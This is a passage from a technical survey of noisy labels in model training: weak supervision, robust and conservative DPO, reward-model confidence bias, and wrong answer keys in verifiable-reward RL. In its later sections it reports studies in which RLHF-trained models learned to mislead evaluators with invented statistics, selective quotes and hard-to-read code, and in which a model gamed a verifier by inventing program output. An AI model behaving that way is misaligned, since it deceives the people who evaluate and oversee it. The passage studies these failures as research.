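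Their own results are consistent with this worry. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to fit those errors. So weak supervision may succeed partly because large models have difficulty imitating small ones.

Burns and colleagues tested what happens when a student can easily imitate its supervisor's errors. In one experiment, the student was a simple classifier that used a language model's internal representation of science questions, and the supervisor used only part of the same representation. The student could therefore reproduce every error, and it hardly improved on its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones at the same rate, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

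A more extreme test on the language tasks added to every question a sentence that gave away the weak label, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The 0.046 figure varied a lot, and the confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but most of its benefit was gone. Real annotators don't write their answers into the question, but a model that can predict those answers from the question alone would be in much the same position. The errors described in earlier sections, such as marking a dialect as offensive, are predictable in this way.

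Burns and colleagues' second doubt is that their students may have seen similar questions, with good human answers, during pretraining. They tested this with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older network with an accuracy of 56.6%, and the better of two students reached 64.2%, a PGR of 41.5%. So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers before. The experiment doesn't address human errors, since AlexNet is also a model. They propose a closer test, which they did not run, in which eight- or nine-year-olds would label the data for a strong language model.

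## Noisy human preferences in reward models and preference training

Human judgement enters a chatbot's training mostly through comparisons, in which annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Because the label has only two possible values, random errors are fairly easy to correct with formulas from earlier sections. Errors that many annotators share are much harder to correct. For example, if annotators tend to choose the answer that sounds more confident, training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

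### From a comparison to a loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives every answer a score and estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. In the second stage, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

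Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It keeps the same loss but takes the score from the chatbot's own probabilities:

score of an answer = β × log(probability now / probability before training)

Here β sets how close the chatbot stays to its starting point. With β = 0.1, if training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the gap is 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14.

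For a given pair, the loss is lowest when the reward gap equals ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the label favours answer A. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses this to show how noise distorts what DPO learns. If people prefer A with probability 0.95, the best gap is 2.94. If annotators also flip 10% of their labels at random, q falls to 0.86 and the best gap to 1.82, so the model underestimates how strongly people prefer A. But most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, and a model that can fit each pair separately can keep widening the gap without limit, whether the label is right or wrong.

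### How often annotators disagree

Annotators differ greatly in reliability. In one of the datasets that Ghiasvand and colleagues used to test REALM, 4,048 crowd workers labelled whether comments were personal attacks, and their agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. That was a classification task, but companies hire people in similar ways to compare model answers.

Little is publicly known about the working conditions of people who rate chatbot answers. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarises interviews in The Guardian with raters who described unclear instructions, little training and medical questions they weren't qualified to judge. One also complained of "unrealistic time limits", and the article's writer, who has done similar work, found the deadlines too short as well. These are a few people's accounts, so they can't show how common the problems are.

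Even motivated raters make many mistakes when time is short. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 experienced English readers to judge a model's answers to two-option questions about long passages. The readers had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They were wrong 41 to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same study's programming task, different evaluators' judgements had a correlation of only 0.63.

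Raters in a hurry can make random errors, but they also make systematic ones. A rater who reads both answers but can't check them will go by tone, length or whether the answer agrees with the user. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or long. These errors consistently favour the same kind of answer, so a model can learn them. The methods in the next four subsections deal only with random errors.

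### Conservative DPO

Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in 2023, as Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe. It assumes that annotators flip a share ε of the labels and uses the loss

(1 − ε) × loss for the given label + ε × loss for the opposite label

This is label smoothing for two classes, with a target of 1 − ε for the chosen answer and ε for the rejected one. On a single pair, the loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 1 − ε, so the best gap is

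ln((1 − ε)/ε)

At ε = 0.1 this is ln 9, or about 2.2, whereas the best gap under ordinary DPO is unbounded. With β = 0.1, a gap of 2.2 still means that training has changed the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Small changes per token can produce a factor this large, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a 200-token answer, raising each token's probability by about 12% would be enough.

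The finite gap also keeps the penalty for moving away from the starting model effective. Ordinary DPO treats labels as certain, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, however large β is, and the penalty loses its effect. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that soft targets are enough to prevent this.

Random noise already softens the labels on average, and conservative DPO, like label smoothing, softens them further. For the pair above, with q = 0.86, it lowers the learned probability to 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.79, further from the true value of 0.95.

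### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO instead applies backward correction, which makes the average loss over random flips equal the loss on the correct labels. With ε = 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the loss for the given label minus 0.125 times the loss for the opposite label. The table compares the best gaps for a pair in which people prefer one response with probability 0.95, when annotators flip 10% of the labels.

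| Method | Best gap when many similar pairs share a prediction | Best gap when the model fits one pair separately |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1.82 | No limit |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.31 | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 2.94 | No limit |

Robust DPO is therefore the only one of the three that recovers the true preference, but it does so only on average across pairs. On a single pair, it pushes the model towards the labelled preference more strongly than ordinary DPO. If the model already gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.99, ordinary DPO widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers with a strength of 0.01 and robust DPO with 0.135, while conservative DPO narrows it with a strength of 0.09. A wrong label therefore does more damage under robust DPO if the model memorises it. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that robust DPO pushes harder in the wrong direction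 when a label is wrong, but argue that correct labels outweigh this on average.

Their analysis implies that, when a fraction ε of labels is wrong, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with correct labels. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

They also considered forward correction, which adds the noise to the model's predictions, but rejected it because its average loss differs from the loss on correct labels. It would still have been a useful comparison, because it leads to the right probabilities if the assumed noise rate is right, and it slows memorisation.

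### Results with synthetic and real noise

In their first experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true preferences, and they flipped the preference in 40% of the 10,000 training pairs at random. They tried each loss in DPO and in training a reward model for PPO. Each model's score is the classifier's average rating of the reviews it completed, where 1 is best. Models trained on correct labels scored 0.99 with both DPO and PPO.

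The second experiment used Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with no added noise. The true noise rate is unknown, and the researchers set ε to 0.1. A language model compared each new answer with the one the annotators had chosen, and the figures show the percentage improvement over the starting model in how often it preferred the new answer.

| Loss | Film reviews, DPO, 40% flipped | Film reviews, PPO, 40% flipped | Dialogue, GPT-2 Large | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B |
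|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.78 | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Smoothed (conservative) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Unbiased correction (robust) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The unbiased correction did best each time. The film-review test suits it because the flips were random, the researchers knew the noise rate, and DPO training covered only about 1.6 passes over the data, leaving little opportunity for memorisation. The dialogue gains are smaller and less certain. The researchers chose ε = 0.1 because it gave robust DPO its best accuracy on test data, then used the same value for conservative DPO, which might have done better with a different value.

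Smoothing made DPO worse in all three tests, but it helped when the researchers trained a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues had already used the same smoothed loss for reward models in 2024 and, according to Chowdhury and colleagues, found that it improved on ordinary RLHF when preferences were noisy. Wang and colleagues also tried flipping some suspicious labels. Flipping corrects a wrong label, whereas smoothing only weakens its effect, but flipping helps only if more than half of the flipped labels were wrong.

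### Newer methods for random errors

Using one smoothing rate ε for every pair treats obvious and close choices alike. In *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) change the rate during training. They group pairs by how confident the model is about them and set each group's rate to the share of its labels that contradict the model. For example, if the model gives its preferred answer a probability of about 0.8 in a group and 30% of the labels disagree, the rate is 0.3. They tested the method on two chatbots with 7 and 15 billion parameters and describe the results as competitive with DPO. According to their theory, the method leaves the model underconfident, since it learns a probability of 0.82 when the true one is 0.9.

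A second approach gives less weight to labels that look wrong. DPO does the opposite, because its gradient is largest when the model ranks a pair differently from the label. *ROPO* (2024) identifies this as a weakness and proposes a more conservative weight. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct. In the simplest version of this calculation, with a noise rate of 10% and a model that gives the chosen answer a probability of only 0.1, the label is correct with probability

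0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

and so counts about half as much as a certain one.

A third approach is to use a bounded loss. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use losses whose values for the two possible labels add up to a constant, like the mean absolute error discussed earlier. They prove that the resulting reward still ranks answers correctly under noise, and that a correct ranking is enough to improve the chatbot. However, a correct ranking does not determine how large the gaps between rewards should be, so the method corrects the choice between answers but not the probabilities.

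*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes training the chatbot to match a separate reward model's scores. This approach moves the difficulty to the reward model, which has to learn from the same noisy preferences.

### Differences of taste

These methods all treat a minority label as a probable mistake, but people may want different things. Suppose 70% of users prefer a short answer and 30% a long one, and all of them label correctly. Ordinary DPO learns the right probability that a user prefers the short answer, 0.70. With ε = 0.1, conservative DPO learns 0.66 and robust DPO 0.75. With ε = 0.3, robust DPO treats the whole minority as noise and pushes the probability towards 1, so the model becomes overconfident about what people want.

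A 70/30 split in preference labels could come from differences in taste alone, from users who all have the same preference but choose wrongly 30% of the time, or from a 75/25 split in taste with 10% random errors. The labels alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, but asking the same people again would help. If everyone prefers the short answer and independently chooses wrongly 30% of the time, a person will repeat their first choice only 58% of the time, whereas someone with a settled taste will repeat it nearly always.

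The objection is therefore strong for matters of style. It applies even to REALM, which takes more care by estimating each annotator's reliability, because a person with unusual tastes can look unreliable. Ghiasvand and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a reference answer and cite researchers who keep disagreement as information. For example, Davani and colleagues trained models in 2022 to predict each annotator's label separately and got better results than with majority voting.

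A preference for a false answer is hard to defend as a matter of taste, though. An annotator who prefers the wrong year for the signing of a treaty has made an error, even if most people would make the same choice. Repeating the question won't reveal the error, because a shared bias is as stable as a taste, so detecting it requires questions with known answers.

### Why these methods leave shared errors in place

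Suppose one answer is wrong but sounds certain, the other is right but hedged, and 60% of annotators choose the wrong one. Ordinary DPO learns a preference probability of 0.60 for the wrong answer. With ε = 0.1, conservative DPO learns 0.58 and robust DPO 0.625, so both still rank the wrong answer higher. Both corrections assume that a label is more likely to be right than wrong, which is false for this kind of pair. Estimating whether each label is correct doesn't fix this either. With a 10% noise rate, the calculation above gives the wrong labels a 93% chance of being correct and the right ones 86%, because it uses the model's learned preference as evidence.

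### Models that learn to convince their evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of training a model on rewards with such errors. For reading comprehension, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to choose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and to argue for its choice. They then trained it with PPO, using one of two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's judgements of such arguments, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter code model and based its reward on the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate the few simple tests that the human evaluators tended to write.

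Evaluators then judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after this training. The answers from after training were hardly more correct, but the evaluators approved them more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
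| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reading models had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotation and internally consistent arguments. The first model's errors had been easier to catch because its arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. The incorrect programs became harder to read but passed the tests evaluators wrote.

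These changes probably came from flaws in the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often. The evaluators also worked at least as hard on the later answers, spending slightly more time on the programs. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators' judgements were less accurate than guessing. If developers used those judgements as labels for another round of training, most labels would be wrong, and corrections that require a noise rate below 50% would no longer apply.

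The evaluators had only three minutes for a long passage or ten for a program, and people with more time might catch more errors. However, the task-specific reward model was trained on judgements from people with no time limit, and training with it still produced misleading answers. The programming result shows the effect of a reward that resembles human judgement, but that reward contained no human labels. Wen and colleagues also didn't measure the models' own confidence, so the experiment shows how training can make users overconfident, but not whether it makes models badly calibrated.

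### Higher rewards for sounding certain

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how certainty affects the reward by changing only the confidence stated with an answer. It took answers from a standard set of comparisons and added a random score of 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. A reward model and a DPO-trained model both consistently scored the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one, even for answers that people had rejected.

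Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the leader of a standard ranking, on answers that began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the right answer was the hedged one, their accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

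Reward models may penalise doubt more than they reward emphasis. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes 2024 research in which reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with strengthening words, and gave negative scores to statements with weakening words. A chatbot trained on such rewards would learn to leave out "I think" rather than to add "definitely".

The effect on a chatbot's calibration is less consistent. The same paper mentions a 2023 finding that RLHF worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved the calibration of confidence stated as a number. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and found that ratings were more concentrated at the top of the scale after RLHF or DPO. They conclude that PPO worsens calibration, but in their results for Llama-3-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons.

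The two findings are compatible because RLHF also changed the model's accuracy. When the model answered directly on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, RLHF raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% and lowered its ECE from 0.208 to 0.173. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus the ECE, so its confidence rose from about 92.6% to 93.7%, a smaller increase than in its accuracy.

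### Calibrated rewards

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to remove the advantage of stated confidence. PPO-M further trains the reward model on copies of each chosen and rejected answer with high and low confidence attached. Its loss is

−log σ(chosen, high − chosen, low) − log σ(rejected, low − rejected, high)

where each term stands for the reward model's score. The reward model therefore learns to reward high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

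PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, gets the score r for what remains, and compares it with a running average of past scores. With confidence s on a scale from 0 to 1, the new reward is

r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.2 if it states 0.2. An answer that scores 0.5 gets a reward of 0.1 if the model states 0.9, and 0.8 if it states 0.2.

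The table shows results for Llama-3-8B answering without reasoning first. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | ECE, before RLHF | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C | AUROC, PPO | AUROC, PPO-M | AUROC, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
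| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Both methods lowered the ECE on every dataset, with accuracy mostly close to that of ordinary PPO. But confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, and no better overall than under PPO. The improvement therefore came largely from lower confidence on all answers, which helps little with selective answering. Results on mathematics were still very poor, with about 11% accuracy and average confidence above 90%.

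This may be because the PPO-C reward is linear in the confidence s, so the best confidence is 1 for an answer the model expects to score above average and 0 for any other. A confidence of 0.7 is never the best choice, even when the model has a 70% chance of being right. PPO-C and PPO-M also calibrate confidence to human preference instead of truth. If annotators chose a persuasive wrong answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to reward high confidence in it.

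Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal state instead. They average its hidden states for hedged answers, subtract the average for direct answers, and remove the component along the resulting direction before the model calculates a score. Afterwards, all five reward models favoured direct wording on questions where they ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where they ranked them wrongly. Their preference for hedging therefore tracked real uncertainty, a link that is mostly absent from the AUROC figures for PPO-M and PPO-C.

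The same edit also reduced length bias, which can favour either long or short answers. An older reward model scored long correct answers too highly. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, scored them so low that a short wrong answer sometimes ranked higher. The edit didn't work well for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. Fein and colleagues suggest that removing a single direction can't correct sycophancy because agreement is too entangled with other features of an answer, including its real quality.

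## Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

A program can check the answers to many mathematics and programming problems, so developers can train models on these problems without a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each problem, and a verifier rewards those that match an answer key or pass a set of tests. Keys and tests contain errors, but these errors affect training differently than wrong labels do in ordinary training. A wrong key can reinforce an error only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer; otherwise the model learns nothing from the problem.

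### Comparing eight answers

Most research on the subject uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. The reward r is 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for any other. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the model answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. With the correct key, the mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.48. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.375/0.48 = 0.77. The table shows what happens with other keys.

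| Key | Advantage of each "12" | Advantage of each "15" | Advantage of the "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 15 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 9 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the key is 15, training reinforces that error and makes the correct answer less likely. If the key is 9, the one answer that matches it gets the largest advantage in the table, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the advantage of rare matches. If the key is 40, every reward is zero, so the model learns nothing from the eight answers.

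Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong answer key "active noise" if the model can produce that answer and "inactive noise" if it can't. In practice the distinction is a matter of degree. In eight attempts, an answer with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once, and an answer with a probability of 10% has a 57% chance.

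Cross-entropy pushes hardest towards the labels the model finds least likely, whereas reinforcement learning pushes only weakly towards them. The average reward on a problem is the probability p that the model's answer matches the key, so maximising it is the same as minimising 1 − p, the mean absolute error from an earlier section. With two possible answers, a p of 0.01 and a very large group of sampled answers, GRPO pushes the key's score up with a strength of √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.10. The strength is 0.01 for mean absolute error and 0.99 for cross-entropy. Reinforcement learning is therefore fairly well protected against wrong keys that the model finds implausible, but not against wrong keys that match mistakes it is already inclined to make.

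### How often keys and tests are wrong

The most detailed recent evidence comes from audits of benchmarks, which developers use to test models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 programming problems drawn from real software projects. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function named "get_annotation" that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description hadn't asked for. The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, but even if all the others were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

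OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review assisted by AI agents found 200 of 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

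In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62%).

The verifier can make mistakes even when the key is correct, for instance by treating "0.5" as different from "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. In another, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the key.

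### Training with up to 90% wrong keys

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 800 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. They made between 10% and 90% of the answer keys wrong. For inactive noise, they replaced the key with text the model was very unlikely to produce. For active noise, they replaced it with one of the model's own wrong answers, taken during training.

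They tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks and on three out-of-distribution benchmarks, which cover science and other academic subjects and so differ from the training problems. The figures are average scores in per cent.

| Wrong keys | Inactive noise, mathematics | Inactive noise, other subjects | Active noise, mathematics | Active noise, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
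| Before training | 24.8 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 27.7 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 60.9 | 38.2 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 58.0 | 37.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 54.7 | 35.0 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 51.8 | 21.7 | 25.8 |

With 90% active noise, the model performed worse than before training. With 90% inactive noise, it still gained more than 11 points in mathematics, although only 80 problems had correct keys. At noise rates between 30% and 70%, the two kinds did similar damage in mathematics, but active noise did clearly more damage in other subjects.

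The mathematics score hardly changed between 50% and 90% inactive noise, although the number of correct keys fell from 400 to 80. This suggests that much of the gain over the untrained model doesn't depend on having many correct keys. The active noise was somewhat artificial because Yang and colleagues chose the wrong keys from answers the model had just given, so each key always matched at least one of the model's answers. A real key contains a fixed answer that the model may or may not give.

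### Testing the older regularisers

With half the answer keys wrong, Yang and colleagues also tried three methods from earlier sections: the confidence penalty, label smoothing and small-loss selection. They applied the first two to every token. The figures in brackets are changes from plain GRPO.

| Method | Active noise, mathematics | Active noise, other subjects | Inactive noise, mathematics | Inactive noise, other subjects |
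|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 35.5 | 49.1 | 36.1 | 57.2 |
| Confidence penalty | 36.6 (+1.1) | 56.2 (+7.1) | 38.1 (+2.0) | 58.4 (+1.2) |
| Label smoothing | 35.1 (−0.4) | 42.4 (−6.7) | 37.9 (+1.8) | 57.9 (+0.7) |
| Small-loss selection | 18.1 (−17.4) | 22.9 (−26.2) | 36.6 (+0.5) | 51.6 (−5.6) |
| Random selection of problems | 34.8 (−0.7) | 35.5 (−13.6) | 38.0 (+1.9) | 55.0 (−2.2) |
| Online label refinement | 41.9 (+6.4) | 53.9 (+4.8) | 44.9 (+8.8) | 61.0 (+3.8) |

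Under active noise, small-loss selection left the model with lower scores than it had before training. In classification, a low loss early in training suggests that a label is correct, but in GRPO it often means that all eight answers earned the same reward. The method therefore favours problems from which the model learns nothing.

The confidence penalty did better than label smoothing in every column, though only slightly under inactive noise. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Possibly the penalty keeps the model's answers varied, so the correct one still appears in the group, while smoothing also moves probability to tokens that make no sense in context. But the scores on other subjects seem volatile. Choosing problems at random lowered them by 13.6 points under active noise, so changes of around 7 points may not be meaningful without repeated runs.

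### Online label refinement

Yang and colleagues' own method relies on early learning, like several methods in earlier sections. In the first part of training, the model's most common answer became correct more often even on problems with wrong keys, because learning from the correct keys improved its reasoning generally. Later, the problems with wrong keys fell behind. Online label refinement therefore replaces suspicious keys with the model's own answers:

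1. For the first few passes over the data, the model trains on the original keys. On each pass, the method records the most common of the eight answers to each problem and its share of the eight.
2. After that, it fits a straight line through the recorded shares. The slope must be above 0.05, which means that the share has been rising by more than 5 percentage points per pass.
3. It also checks that the current most common answer is the one that has been most common on the largest number of passes.
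4. If a problem meets both conditions, the model trains on its own most common answer instead of the key. Otherwise the original key stays in place.

Suppose the correct answer was the most common on five passes, with 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5 of the eight answers. The slope is 0.10, so this answer replaces the key. If the counts were 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7, the slope would be only 0.04 and the original key would stay, even though the model gave the correct answer more often from the start.

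When active noise made half the keys wrong, the most common answer was correct on just over 60% of the problems before refinement began and on more than 80% afterwards. Among the problems the method selected, the most common answer was correct more than 90% of the time. Using only one of the two conditions lowered this figure by about 20 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on the share of wrong keys below which early learning favours the correct answers:

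γG꜀ / (γG꜀ + Gₙ)

G꜀ and Gₙ are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with correct and wrong keys, and γ measures how much learning one correct answer helps with another problem. If the two sizes are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The derivation assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong answer in the key, so it doesn't cover the errors the model is most likely to share with the key.

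Refinement improved the average scores at every noise rate, but at 90% active noise it only brought the mathematics score back to about the untrained level (25.1%). In other subjects, with half the keys wrong through active noise, refinement scored 53.9%, below the confidence penalty (56.2%) and TTRL (57.7%), which ignores the keys and always rewards the most common answer. However, TTRL scored only 36.9% in mathematics, so ignoring the keys also has a drawback.

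The gain of 6.4 points in mathematics also depended heavily on the settings. With five other slope thresholds, the change ranged from −0.1 to +1.9 points. Starting refinement earlier or later reduced the gain to between 0.8 and 1.6 points. On an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the gain under the same noise was 1.2 points in mathematics and 7.2 in other subjects. The method probably helps, but the 6.4-point gain is a poor guide to how much it would help on a new task.

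### Wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes

Earlier work had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers and reported surprisingly little harm. Zhu and Kang found that this was partly because many of the "wrong" keys were right. In a sample of 20, eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the keys using language models and manual checks, which left 12,769 problems with keys that really were wrong.

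Training on these keys gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. It did no better than rewarding every answer with a result in the requested box, correct or not. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

Random numbers as keys were even worse and lowered the model's accuracy below its starting level on every benchmark. A random number rarely matches an answer, so these keys should mostly be inactive noise, but the occasional match may have caused the drop. With the 16 answers per problem used in this experiment, a single match has an advantage of 3.9, and there were no correct keys to counteract it. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem because their inactive keys were text that the model would almost never produce.

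Zhu and Kang then made half the keys wrong and tried five variants of GRPO, including one with forward correction that used the true noise rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO with correct keys. Real errors also reduced accuracy. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original 600 BIRD examples than when trained on the corrected version. Forward correction didn't reliably help there either.

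### Errors that a model can exploit

A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. If these errors occur at random, correct answers still receive a higher average reward than wrong ones, provided the two error rates add up to less than 1. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, correct answers average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. This mostly slows learning. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

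Systematic false positives are more dangerous because a model can learn to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested this on sums with decimal numbers by making the verifier accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code it couldn't run and invent the output. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate verifier.

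The initial error rate did not predict this outcome. Few answers may contain the word at first, but each one that does earns a reward, so the word becomes more common and the error rate rises. A model can adapt more usefully to false negatives. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with an accurate verifier.

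Systematic false positives do not always lead to this kind of exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes a preregistered study of programming tests that accept some wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and that the share of false positives did not grow over 800 training steps.

### Correcting the rewards

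*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) adapts the backward and forward corrections from an earlier section. Backward correction changes the reward to

(r − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

With the rates of 10% and 20% above, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, as they would with an accurate verifier. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the correction completely, so the correction has to come after that step.

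Forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Like a transition matrix, both corrections assume that errors don't depend on the particular question or answer. Wrong answer keys that match a model's mistakes violate that assumption, which would explain why forward correction failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

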